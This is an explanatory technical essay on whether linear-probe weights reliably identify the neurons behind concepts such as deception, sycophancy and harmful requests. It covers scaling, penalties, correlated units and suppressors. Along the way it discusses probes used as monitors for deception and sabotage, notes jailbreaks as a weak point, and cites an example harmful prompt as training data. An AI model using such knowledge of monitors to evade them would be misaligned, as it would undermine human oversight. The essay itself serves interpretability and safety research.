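# Whether probe coefficients identify the internal units that carry safety-relevant concepts

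## How probe weights become a list of neurons

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network. It uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to predict a label for that text, such as whether an answer is honest or deceptive. The probe multiplies each number by a coefficient, or weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

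Each internal number thus has its own coefficient, and researchers often treat the size of a coefficient as a measure of importance. They rank the numbers by the size of their weights and call the top ones the model's "safety neurons" or "hallucination neurons". O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *A Few Bad Neurons*, a study of sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to defer to its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. They write that "larger weights learned by the probe correspond to more important features". Whether that holds depends on which numbers go into the probe, how researchers train it, and what they mean by important.

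### The units a probe can rank

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers that the layers compute for each token are called activations. They vary with the text, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. A "unit" is any single number inside the model that a probe can take as an input. The literature often calls all of these units "neurons". The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as the output of one dimension of any network component. Under that definition, two papers that rank "neurons" can be ranking different kinds of objects.

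Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, keep one running vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from it through a linear projection and then adds its own output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified, the stream after layer i is

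rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the output of the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and mᵢ is the output of its feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. A residual-stream coordinate is one entry of the vector r. Small models have hundreds of coordinates and large ones up to tens of thousands.

An MLP neuron is a hidden unit inside the feedforward block. Modern models typically use a gated design, for which Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, give the matrix formula. For a single neuron k it comes to

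hₖ = φ(gₖ · x) × (uₖ · x)

Here hₖ is the neuron's activation, x is the block's input vector for the token, gₖ and uₖ are vectors of fixed parameters, and φ is a nonlinear function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) write in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Its contribution therefore stays along the same line, and only the strength and sign change with the text. A layer typically has about four times as many MLP neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

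A learned feature does not exist as a separate number until researchers build it. They train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation vector x as a longer vector f with only a few active entries, and to reconstruct x from those entries. The encoding step is

f = g(W(x − b₀) + b₁)

where g is a nonlinear function, traditionally one that turns negative values into zero, and W, b₀ and b₁ are parameters that the autoencoder learns. Each entry of f measures one learned feature, which corresponds to a direction in the original activation space. Researchers turned to such features because single neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, have since argued that MLP neurons are easier to interpret than that history suggests.

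### From labelled examples to a ranking

The procedure starts with two sets of examples that differ in the concept of interest. To find neurons for harmful requests, Behrouzi and colleagues used malicious prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and benign ones such as "What is LLM?". Examples can also be labeled by the model's own output, as in the sycophancy study, which paired sycophantic answers with non-sycophantic ones.

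The researchers then run the model on every example and record the activations. A text has many tokens, but the probe takes one number per unit, so they have to pool each unit's activations across tokens. A common choice is the mean over all tokens. Behrouzi and colleagues instead took each unit's maximum, reasoning that harmful intent may show up at only a few tokens and an average would dilute it. After pooling, each example is a list of activations x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with a label.

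Next comes a logistic regression, which models the probability p that an example has the label:

p = sigmoid(b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The constant b sets the baseline, and wⱼ is the coefficient of unit j. An equivalent form shows what a coefficient means:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

If unit j's activation rises by one while every other unit in the probe stays the same, the log-odds of the label change by wⱼ, so they fall if the weight is negative. The condition that other units stay the same matters because they seldom do in a real model.

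Training looks for the weights that give the correct labels the highest probability. Units often outnumber examples, however, and then many different sets of weights can separate the training data perfectly. A penalty on the size of the weights chooses among them. The researchers minimise

−Σ log P(correct label) + penalty

and the penalty usually takes one of these forms:

- L1, or lasso: λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ|
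- L2, or ridge: λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²
- elastic net: λ₁ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + λ₂ Σⱼ wⱼ²

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly the L1 and L2 terms penalise large weights. An L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, whereas an L2 penalty shrinks all of them but usually leaves them nonzero. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) links each penalty to a way a model might store a concept. L1 suits a concept stored in a few specialised neurons, L2 suits one shared by a group of correlated neurons, and the elastic net is a compromise. The researcher picks the penalty before seeing the weights, so a short list of neurons from an L1 probe reflects that choice as well as the model.

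The last step is to sort the units by |wⱼ| and choose a cutoff. Some researchers keep the top k units or, if the probe was trained with an L1 penalty, every unit with a nonzero weight. Behrouzi and colleagues subtract the layer's mean weight from each weight, divide by the layer's standard deviation, and keep only units with a positive weight and a resulting score above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues take units from the top until they account for 20% of the total absolute weight, which came to about 3% of neurons in the two models they studied.

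The cut-off rule alone can change the list. Suppose a deception probe gives three units the weights 2.0, −1.5 and 0.1. A rule that keeps the two largest weights by absolute size selects the units with weights 2.0 and −1.5, even though high activation of the second unit counts as evidence of honesty. A rule that keeps only large positive weights leaves that unit out.

### Why safety researchers want such lists

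Probes are attractive as monitors mainly because they are cheap. Checking every conversation with a second language model may double a company's computing bill, whereas a probe reuses activations that the model already has to compute, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Their best probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks had a lower error rate than classifiers built on language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has put such probes into its Gemini products. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, remained a weak point. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for sabotage and deception outperformed every text monitor that saw only the model's actions.

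These results support using probes more than they support using lists of units. A monitor has to produce a score, and it can do that with weights spread over thousands of units. The most accurate probes at Google were nonlinear, so they had no single coefficient per unit to rank. A list is useful for finding out what the score responds to or for changing the model.

Auditors want a list of neurons short enough to inspect. Given fifty neurons, a person or an automated agent can look at the texts that activate each one and at what each adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training, although they selected the neurons by activating texts and outputs, without a probe. The same neurons identified harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

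Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can disturb abilities it was not meant to change. Behrouzi and colleagues therefore froze everything except the neurons on their list and trained shared updates for groups of neurons with similar activation patterns. Across the text-only models they tested, the average success rate of jailbreaks fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, with only about 0.4 million trainable parameters per model. This large drop supports the neuron ranking only to the extent that it exceeds what the same training achieves on an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, since training can often produce the same behaviour in more than one way.

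### The sentiment neuron

The practice goes back to *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which trained a recurrent network, a type of language model older than the transformer, to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to the network's 4,096 units to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), reported that the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units". A threshold on just one of them classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for all 4,096. Later researchers applied the idea to grammar and word meaning. Lakretz and colleagues ranked neurons with an L2 penalty, and Dalvi and colleagues used an elastic net. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee,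 Nanda and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to large language models, using probes limited to k neurons, with k as low as 1. Recent safety work uses the same method to list neurons for labels such as harmful, sycophantic or hallucinated.

### Four claims a list can support

The sentence "These forty neurons carry deception" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

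*Detection* is the claim that the listed units together predict the label. Testing it requires measuring the accuracy of a classifier that sees only those units on new examples, and comparing it with the accuracy from the same number of randomly chosen units. Without this comparison, high accuracy can make the list look better than it is, because random units can also predict the label well. When Fan and colleagues predicted parts of speech from neurons of the language model BERT, 30 random neurons gave 81% accuracy and 100 random neurons gave 92%. The top 100 neurons by L2 weight gave 98%, six points more than the same number of random ones.

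*Encoding* is the claim that each listed unit carries information about the label. To support it, a researcher has to show that the unit's activation by itself differs between, for example, honest and deceptive examples. The unit's coefficient describes what it adds when all the other units are already in the probe, so it does not measure this difference. An auditor who inspects neurons one at a time assumes that each one encodes the label.

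*Use* is the claim that the model acts on the units. Supporting it requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes whether the behaviour changes. The usual intervention is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution. Sajjad and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that find what neurons have learned from methods that connect neurons with the model's predictions, and *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also treats predictive accuracy as correlation only. Researchers can also intervene on neurons chosen without probe weights. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) selected about 5% of a model's neurons by another method and restored over 90% of the model's safety performance by patching in activations for those neurons alone.

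*Uniqueness* is the claim that no other units would serve as well. The phrase "the deception neurons" implies it. A researcher can test it by removing the listed units and fitting the probe again, or by fitting the probe on different data and measuring how much the two lists overlap. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) applies the overlap test to one well-known list. Fan and colleagues warn that different sets of neurons can learn the same concept, in which case there is no single correct list.

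The sentiment neuron detects sentiment almost as accurately as the whole network. Its activations form two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative, so it encodes sentiment without help from other units. When Radford and colleagues held it at a fixed positive or negative value while the model wrote reviews, most of the reviews matched that sentiment, which is evidence that the model uses the neuron. It is harder to judge whether other units also encode sentiment. Adding the other 4,095 units raised accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, which could mean either that they contain almost no information about sentiment or that they largely duplicate the neuron's information. Distinguishing these cases would require a probe fitted to the 4,095 units without the sentiment neuron.

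## How scale and penalty strength set the size of a coefficient

A unit's coefficient depends on the scale of its activations and the penalty used in training the probe, as well as on the concept. Scale and penalty affect the coefficient even when the units are uncorrelated.

### The scale of measurement

Because a coefficient is a change in log-odds per one-point rise in activation, its size depends on the scale of measurement. In *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, Gelman (2007) gives the example of regressing men's log earnings on height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and 1549 in miles, although the relation between height and earnings is the same.

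Suppose a researcher multiplies all of unit j's activations by c. The unit enters the probe only through the product wⱼxⱼ, and

(wⱼ / c) × (c xⱼ) = wⱼxⱼ

so dividing the weight by c leaves every prediction unchanged. Without a penalty, training does exactly that, and the unit moves up or down the ranking for no reason connected with the concept.

The scale of a neuron's activation is partly arbitrary. In a gated MLP neuron, doubling the parameter vector uₖ doubles the activation, and halving the neuron's output vector then keeps its contribution to the residual stream the same. The altered model behaves identically on every prompt, but an unpenalised probe gives the neuron half its former coefficient.

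### What a penalty changes

With a penalty, rescaling a unit also changes the probe's predictions. A unit with small activations needs a large weight to have the same effect on the score, and L1 and L2 penalties both rise with the size of the weight.

Linear regression shows the effect exactly, because uncorrelated units have a closed-form solution. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, use it to study scaling. Take a label with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a unit with standard deviation s that has correlation r with the label. Let training minimise half the mean squared error plus a penalty of (λ/2) Σw² for ridge or λ Σ|w| for lasso. The weights are then:

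- least squares: w = r / s
- ridge: w = r s / (s² + λ)
- lasso: w = sign(r) × max(|r| s − λ, 0) / s²

Suppose units A and B each correlate 0.5 with the label, but A has a standard deviation of 1 and B has a standard deviation of 10. They are equally informative, so a sound ranking would rate them equally. The table gives each unit's weight and its standardised coefficient, which is the weight multiplied by the unit's standard deviation.

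| Training | Weight of A | Weight of B | Standardised, A | Standardised, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.25 | 0.0495 | 0.25 | 0.495 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.6 | 0 | 0.044 | 0 | 0.44 |

Under least squares, A's weight is ten times B's, and multiplying each weight by its unit's standard deviation makes the two equal. Under ridge, A's weight is still larger, but the same multiplication makes B's larger, because the penalty halves A's weight and reduces B's by only 1%. Lasso sets A's weight to zero, so only one of two equally good units has a nonzero weight. If the researcher standardises the activations before training, the two units get equal weights, which are 0.25 under ridge and zero under lasso with a penalty of 0.6.

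Changing only the penalty strength can reverse the ranking of two units. In this example, the raw ridge weights of A and B are equal at λ = 10. A has the larger weight below that value and B has the larger weight above it. At λ = 100, A's weight is about 0.005 and B's is about 0.025. With a weak ridge penalty, units rank roughly by r / s, which favours units with small activations. With a very strong one, they rank roughly by r × s, which favours units with large activations.

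Larsson and Wallin also fitted a lasso to real datasets, once after standardising each feature and once after dividing each feature by its largest absolute value. In the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest weights after standardising all had a weight of zero after the other scaling.

Probe researchers differ on whether to standardise activations before training. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which trains a hallucination detector, standardises because an L2 penalty otherwise leaves high-variance coordinates "effectively underregularized regardless of how useful they are". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also standardises its 2,560 residual-stream coordinates. But most earlier work trained on raw activations, according to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026). *LLM Microscope*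 (2025) found virtually identical performance with and without standardising, but this doesn't show that the ranking of units stays the same, because probes with equal accuracy can order their units differently.

For deployment, *Grounding Probes* folds the standardisation into the probe's weights by dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so that the probe can take raw activations as input. The predictions stay the same, but the ranking of the weights can change, so anyone publishing a ranking needs to state which version of the weights it uses.

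### Classes that separate perfectly

Logistic regression, the usual choice for probes, may have no best weights. Suppose one unit's activation is above 3 in every deceptive example and below 3 in every honest one. A probe with the score w(x − 3) then classifies all examples correctly for any positive w. Doubling w moves every probability closer to its correct value of 0 or 1, so the fit keeps improving and no finite weight is optimal. The same happens with many units whenever some weighted sum of them separates the classes.

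A finite optimum exists only if the classes overlap (Candès and Sur, 2018, *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*). Cover had shown that when labels are coin flips unrelated to the inputs, the classes in a large dataset are almost certainly separable once the number of inputs exceeds half the number of examples. Candès and Sur extend this result, showing that for normally distributed inputs the threshold is lower if the labels depend on the inputs or are imbalanced. If 90% of the examples have the same label, about one input for every four examples is enough to make the classes separable.

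Probes often far exceed these thresholds. *Temporal Preference Concepts* had 600 prompts for 2,560 coordinates, more than four coordinates per prompt. At that ratio, a linear probe can separate almost any labelling of its training examples, including a random one. An L2 penalty keeps the weights finite, but its strength then sets their overall size.

Without a penalty, the size depends on when training stops. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps of gradient descent the weights are approximately

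w(t) ≈ ŵ log t

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, the weight vector with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Software packages stop iterating at different points, so their estimates on separable data can differ considerably, according to *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*.

Multiplying all weights by the same number does not change their order, so this growth alone would not change a ranking, but it does make absolute cutoffs and comparisons between separately trained probes unreliable. The ranking can still depend on training time, because the relative sizes of the weights approach those in ŵ very slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1 / log t. It can also depend on the optimiser, since Soudry and colleagues note that other optimisers, such as Adam, have a different bias. The vector ŵ itself minimises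 the sum of squared weights, the same quantity that an L2 penalty uses, so a probe trained on separable data without an explicit penalty still depends on the scale of its units.

### How much activations vary in scale

The tenfold difference between A and B is realistic for the residual stream. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured each coordinate's share of the total variance. The largest coordinate had about 9% on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models, and the top five together had about 19%. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a coordinate with 9% of the variance has a standard deviation about 20 times that of a coordinate with an average share of the remaining variance.

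Peak activations differ widely between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. The largest activation ranged from 122 in a small Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. It occurred in the residual stream in 22 models. Twenty models had at least one "massive activation", a coordinate above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median size in the same token's vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the peak was 13,248 and the median was 5.

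A unit with a high peak can still have a low standard deviation across examples. Massive activations occur at a single token position and barely change with the input, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). A probe that uses a different token misses them, and one that uses each unit's maximum gets nearly the same value for every example. Averaging over all tokens makes the value depend on text length, since a value of 13,248 at one position adds about 132 to the average of a 100-token text but 66 to that of a 200-token text. The unit's average then varies widely and mainly measures length, which may well differ between honest and deceptive answers. Averaging over the response tokens alone, as *Grounding Probes* does, avoids this if the massive activation is in the prompt.

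Layers also differ in scale. Chen and colleagues found that peak activations in Qwen2.5 rise sharply in early or middle layers and stay high, while those in Gemma grow gradually. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports peaks near 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model. If a probe uses unstandardised activations from several layers, the same penalty constrains the coefficients of high-variance layers less. Sajjad and colleagues describe the differences in variance between layers as striking and advise standardising before any neuron probing.

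Evidence suggests that high-variance units aren't the ones that matter most to the model, so a penalty that spares them may do harm. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the eight directions with the most variance had about a fifth of the effect of random directions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction its probes used to tell true statements from false ones accounted for under 4% of the variance at layer 25 in six of nine tasks. Both results concern directions that combine many coordinates, so they don't show that any particular high-variance coordinate is unimportant.

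### Standardising and its critics

Standardising inputs before training removes the arbitrary scale. Gelman recommends doing this by default, dividing by two standard deviations to make numeric inputs comparable with yes/no ones. In his regression of party identification, the raw coefficients were −0.98 for being Black and 0.49 for parents' party. After rescaling, the coefficient for parents' party was 1.66, the larger of the two in absolute value. *Suggested guidelines in reporting results from mediation analysis, standardized or unstandardized?* goes further and endorses ranking predictors by their absolute standardised coefficients.

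If the units are uncorrelated and the label is standardised, a unit's standardised least-squares coefficient equals its correlation with the label. Ranking uncorrelated units by this coefficient gives the same order as ranking them by the t-statistic, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. *Which variables have the biggest effect?*, a teaching note based on the work of Johan Bring, gives the general form of this result.

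King (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, objects that standardising adds no information, so it cannot give two variables a meaningful common scale if they had none before. He also shows that the standardised coefficient depends on the spread of the data as well as the relation between the variables. In his example, three data points give a slope of 0.25 and a standardised coefficient of 0.50. Adding a fourth point exactly on the fitted line leaves the slope at 0.25, but because the point is far from the others, the standardised coefficient rises to about 0.98.

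Adding prompts on a topic that strongly activates one unit can likewise raise that unit's standardised coefficient in a probe, even if the relationship between its activation and the label hasn't changed. This is partly desirable for detection, because a monitor has to separate the texts it will receive, and a unit that never varies across those texts can't help. But two lists of units from different prompt collections may disagree only because the units' activations are spread differently in each collection.

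In *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986) reject standardised coefficients as measures of effect. A unit's standard deviation describes how much it varied in a dataset, not how the model would behave if a researcher changed the unit. Standardising therefore cannot show that the model uses a unit, even if the probe can detect a concept from it. Bring's own criticism, as Gelman summarises it, is that standardising uses a unit's overall spread, while the coefficient assumes that all other units stay fixed. These are consistent only if the units are uncorrelated.

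Even when units are standardised, a penalty can drop those that rarely fire, and many learned features are zero on most texts. Suppose two on/off units each raise the predicted value by 1 when they fire, one on half of the examples and the other on 1%. Their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.1, and their standardised coefficients have the same values. A lasso penalty of 0.1 on the standardised units keeps the common unit and drops the rare one, although both have the same effect when they fire.

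Larsson and Wallin simulated 500 observations of 1,000 on/off features, 20 of which had a true weight of 1. Without scaling, the lasso consistently gave a weight of zero to the true feature that took the same value in 99% of observations. Dividing each feature by its variance corrects this bias for the lasso, and dividing by its standard deviation corrects it for ridge, once the weights are converted back to the original scale. Both corrections make the estimates noisier. No scaling corrects the bias for the elastic net, which needs a separate penalty for each weight.

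A rare unit's weight is noisy because the unit fires in only a few examples. For a single on/off unit, an unpenalised logistic weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio (*Bring More Data!*). If the unit fires in 10 of 500 deceptive examples and 1 of 500 honest ones, the weight is about 2.3. If it fired in none of the honest examples, the weight would have no finite value.

Whether a rare unit should rank high depends on what the ranking is for. Gelman suggests that comparing "on" with "off" may overstate the importance of a trait that few people have. This concern makes sense when the goal is to explain variation across a whole population. An auditor looking for a unit that fires only on requests for help with a weapon would care more about what each firing indicates, and so would want the weight per firing and its uncertainty.

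### When the ranking is correct

For uncorrelated units, absolute weights give the right order of predictive strength under these conditions:

- The units have equal standard deviations, or the researcher standardised them before training and ranks the weights from that fit. The penalty is the same for every unit. With squared error, the weights are then r for least squares, r / (1 + λ) for ridge and, in absolute size, max(|r| − λ, 0) for lasso. All of these keep the units in order of correlation, except that lasso ties the weakest ones at zero.
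- The differences between weights exceed sampling error. With 500 examples, a weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.045. Among 2,500 units that carry no information, the largest correlation would be about 0.16 by chance.
- In a logistic probe, the classes overlap or the penalty is explicit. The formulas above hold only approximately for such a probe.
- "Strength" means how closely a unit varies with the label in this dataset, so a rare unit may rank low however much each firing reveals.

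The requirement that units be uncorrelated is the hardest to meet. In a sample of 500 examples, at most 499 units that vary can be mutually uncorrelated. A probe on 2,500 units therefore has correlated inputs in its training data, even if the units are independent across the wider range of inputs the model receives.

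## What correlated units do to a ranking by weight

Suppose two standardised units correlate 0.9 with each other. Unit 1 correlates 0.51 with the label and unit 2 correlates 0.49. The units are almost interchangeable, but least squares gives them weights of 0.36 and 0.16. If the label correlations are 0.53 and 0.47 instead, the weights are 0.56 and −0.04. Unit 2 then drops to the bottom of the ranking, although by itself it predicts the label almost as well as unit 1.

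### How correlation magnifies small differences

Let r₁ and r₂ be the units' correlations with the label, and ρ their correlation with each other. Because the units and the label all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the mean squared error of the prediction w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is

1 + w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂ − 2r₁w₁ − 2r₂w₂

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are zero, which gives

w₁ + ρw₂ = r₁

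ρw₁ + w₂ = r₂

So a unit's correlation with the label equals its own weight plus ρ times the weight of the other unit. Solving for the weights gives

w₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Adding and subtracting these makes the source of the trouble easier to see:

w₁ + w₂ = (r₁ + r₂) / (1 + ρ)

w₁ − w₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9, the weights sum to 0.53 in both examples, but the difference between them is 10 times the difference between the label correlations. With ρ = 0.99, the factor would be 100.

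Sampling error grows in the same way. With 500 examples and true label correlations of 0.51 and 0.49, the standard error is about 0.04 for the sum of the weights but about 0.17 for their difference. The data determine the pair's joint weight quite well but give little information about how to split it. In roughly one sample in eight, unit 2 would get the larger weight.

Predictive accuracy doesn't determine how the weight is split between correlated units either. In the first example, the best weights explain 26.5% of the label's variance, and two equal weights of 0.26 explain 26.3%.

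*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) uses the same formula to classify the possible effects of correlation between two predictors. When both correlate positively with the outcome, the weaker one gets a negative weight if ρ exceeds the smaller outcome correlation divided by the larger. In the first example above, that ratio is 0.49 / 0.51, or 0.96, and both weights stay positive. In the second, it is 0.47 / 0.53, or 0.89, just below ρ = 0.9, so the weaker unit gets a negative weight. A rule that keeps only positive weights, like the one in *NeST*, would therefore discard that unit even though its activation rises with the label.

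The table gives four of their examples. Unit 1 always correlates 0.44 with the label and 0.60 with unit 2.

| Unit 2's correlation with the label | Weight of unit 1 | Weight of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.41 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −0.73 |

In the first three rows, the weight of unit 2 grows in absolute size as its relation to the label weakens. The first row is the most common case, according to Nickerson and Brown. Even in that row, a unit with three quarters of unit 1's correlation with the label gets only about a quarter of unit 1's weight.

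A flipped sign can occur even when the fit is correct. Nickerson and Brown show that, for yes/no variables, it is the same phenomenon as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation reverses once the data are divided into groups. In a well-known medical dataset, a less invasive treatment for kidney stones succeeded more often than open surgery overall (83% against 78%), but open surgery succeeded more often on both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). This happened because surgeons used open surgery mostly on large stones, which are harder to treat. A learned feature could likewise fire more often in deceptive answers than in honest ones overall, but less often when long and short answers are compared separately. Its correlation with the label would then be positive, while its weight in a probe that also includes length would be negative. Both numbers would be correct,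 but only the correlation describes what an auditor sees when looking at the feature alone.

### Suppressors

The third row of the table is a case of suppression. A suppressor is a unit that on its own carries no information about the label but gets weight in the probe because it cancels noise in another unit.

Imagine that unit 1 responds to deception and also to the length of an answer, while unit 2 responds only to length. Length is unrelated to deception in this dataset. Unit 1 correlates 0.5 with the label, unit 2 correlates 0 with it, and the two units correlate 0.6 with each other. Least squares gives

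w₁ = 0.5 / 0.64 = 0.78

w₂ = −0.3 / 0.64 = −0.47

The probe uses unit 2 to subtract the length signal from unit 1, which leaves a cleaner measure of deception. The explained variance rises from 25% to 39%, so a monitor should keep unit 2. But anyone who reads the weights as a list of deception units will include unit 2, which has nothing to do with deception.

When a suppressor cancels noise in a single unit, its weight is −ρ times that unit's weight, so it ranks below that unit. It can still outrank other informative units. For example, a unit that correlates 0.4 with the label and is uncorrelated with both the suppressor and the unit it corrects would get a weight of 0.4, less than the suppressor's 0.47.

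With more units, a suppressor can even rank first by absolute weight. Suppose two units each correlate 0.5 with the label, 0.6 with each other and 0.6 with a suppressor that is uncorrelated with the label. Each informative unit gets a weight of 0.57, and the suppressor gets −0.68 because it cancels noise in both. Probes routinely have thousands of predictors, but Nickerson and Brown note that statisticians have not much investigated suppression with more than two.

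### Weights that extract a signal and patterns that show it

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and mapped the weights. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call it a widespread misconception that measurement channels with large weights are strongly related to the experimental condition. They constructed an example with two channels in which the classes differ only in channel 1. Channel 1 correlates 0.83 with the class, and channel 2 correlates 0.04. The best linear classifier, whose score correlates 0.92 with the class, gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, partly because channel 2 varies much less. After standardising, the weight of channel 2 is still a little over 40% of that of channel 1, even though channel 2 contains no signal.

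Haufe and colleagues distinguish two sets of numbers. The *extraction filter* w combines the channels into an estimate of the signal:

ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The *activation pattern* a describes how the signal appears in each channel:

xⱼ = aⱼŝ + noise

Probe coefficients are a filter, which has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. We cannot tell from a single weight which of these it contributes to. The entry aⱼ of the pattern is zero for any channel that is uncorrelated with the estimated signal.

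For a probe with one output, they prove that the pattern corresponding to a filter is

a = Cw / var(ŝ)

where C is the covariance matrix of the channels. Dividing by the variance of the score changes every entry by the same factor, so it does not affect a ranking. In the deception example, multiplying by C gives

1 × 0.78 + 0.6 × (−0.47) = 0.5

0.6 × 0.78 + 1 × (−0.47) = 0

This recovers the two label correlations, and the suppressor drops out.

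They tested the correction on simulated 64-channel recordings made of 10% signal, 60% a distractor partly overlapping the signal, and 30% other noise. Over 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, they compared the raw weights and corrected patterns of logistic classifiers with the signal's true pattern. The raw weights correlated with it at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. The corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99 for all three classifiers, even though the underlying weights looked very different. The classifiers also put large weights on a region that contained only the distractor. Those weights were stable across datasets and would have passed a significance test, so neither stability nor significance rules out a suppressor.

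Penalties helped in this simulation, but Haufe and colleagues argue that they do not make weights interpretable in general. The number of nonzero weights in a filter can be much smaller or much larger than the number of channels in which the extracted signal appears. In the deception example, lasso removes the suppressor only if the penalty exceeds about 0.19. With a penalty of 0.1, the weights are 0.53 and −0.22.

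The correction formula returns a pattern for any linear probe, even an inaccurate one, because the pattern describes how the probe's *score* appears in the units. Whether this is also the pattern of deception depends on how well the score tracks deception. If noise remains in the score, units that carry the noise will show up in the pattern too. Haufe and colleagues therefore suggest checking the probe's accuracy on new data before interpreting its pattern.

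The pattern also cannot separate correlated signals. If deceptive answers in the training data tend to be longer, a unit that tracks only length will have a nonzero entry in the pattern. That unit does vary with the label, but an auditor who concludes that it represents deception will be wrong. Data in which length and deception vary independently would solve this problem, but no reweighting of the same data can.

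Using covariances also makes the ranking depend on scale again. In the simulation, each channel's covariance with the label recovered the true pattern about as well as the corrected weights did. Correlation scored only 0.87 because the distractor added variance to some of the channels that carried the signal. But a channel with a very large amplitude and only a slight relation to the label can dominate a ranking by covariance. The residual stream has coordinates like this, so standardising first may be safer there.

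The correction makes a least-squares probe unnecessary. The probe's weights are C⁻¹ times the covariances between the units and the label, so multiplying them by C returns those covariances, which a researcher could have calculated one unit at a time. With a penalty or a logistic loss, the equivalence is only approximate. In either case, the pattern is evidence about which units encode the concept, while the weights are evidence about what the probe needs to detect it.

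The correlation between a unit and the probe's score, which statisticians call a structure coefficient, is a standardised form of the unit's pattern entry. According to *Investigating bias in squared regression structure coefficients*, a low weight with a high structure coefficient indicates collinearity, and a high weight with a low structure coefficient indicates suppression.

Neither a unit's probe weight nor its pattern value shows that the model uses the unit. Haufe and colleagues motivate their work with a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. A researcher planning an ablation has a similar question, but the pattern can include a unit whose signal no later layer uses. Ablating that unit would not change the model's output.

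### What penalties do with copies

An L2 penalty makes the split between correlated units much more stable. With a ridge penalty of strength λ, the difference between the two weights becomes

w₁ − w₂ = (r₁ − r₂) / (1 − ρ + λ)

At λ = 1, the units that correlate 0.53 and 0.47 with the label get weights of 0.20 and 0.15 instead of 0.56 and −0.04. The suppressor's weight in the deception example also shrinks, from −0.47 to −0.08, while unit 1 still has a weight of 0.27.

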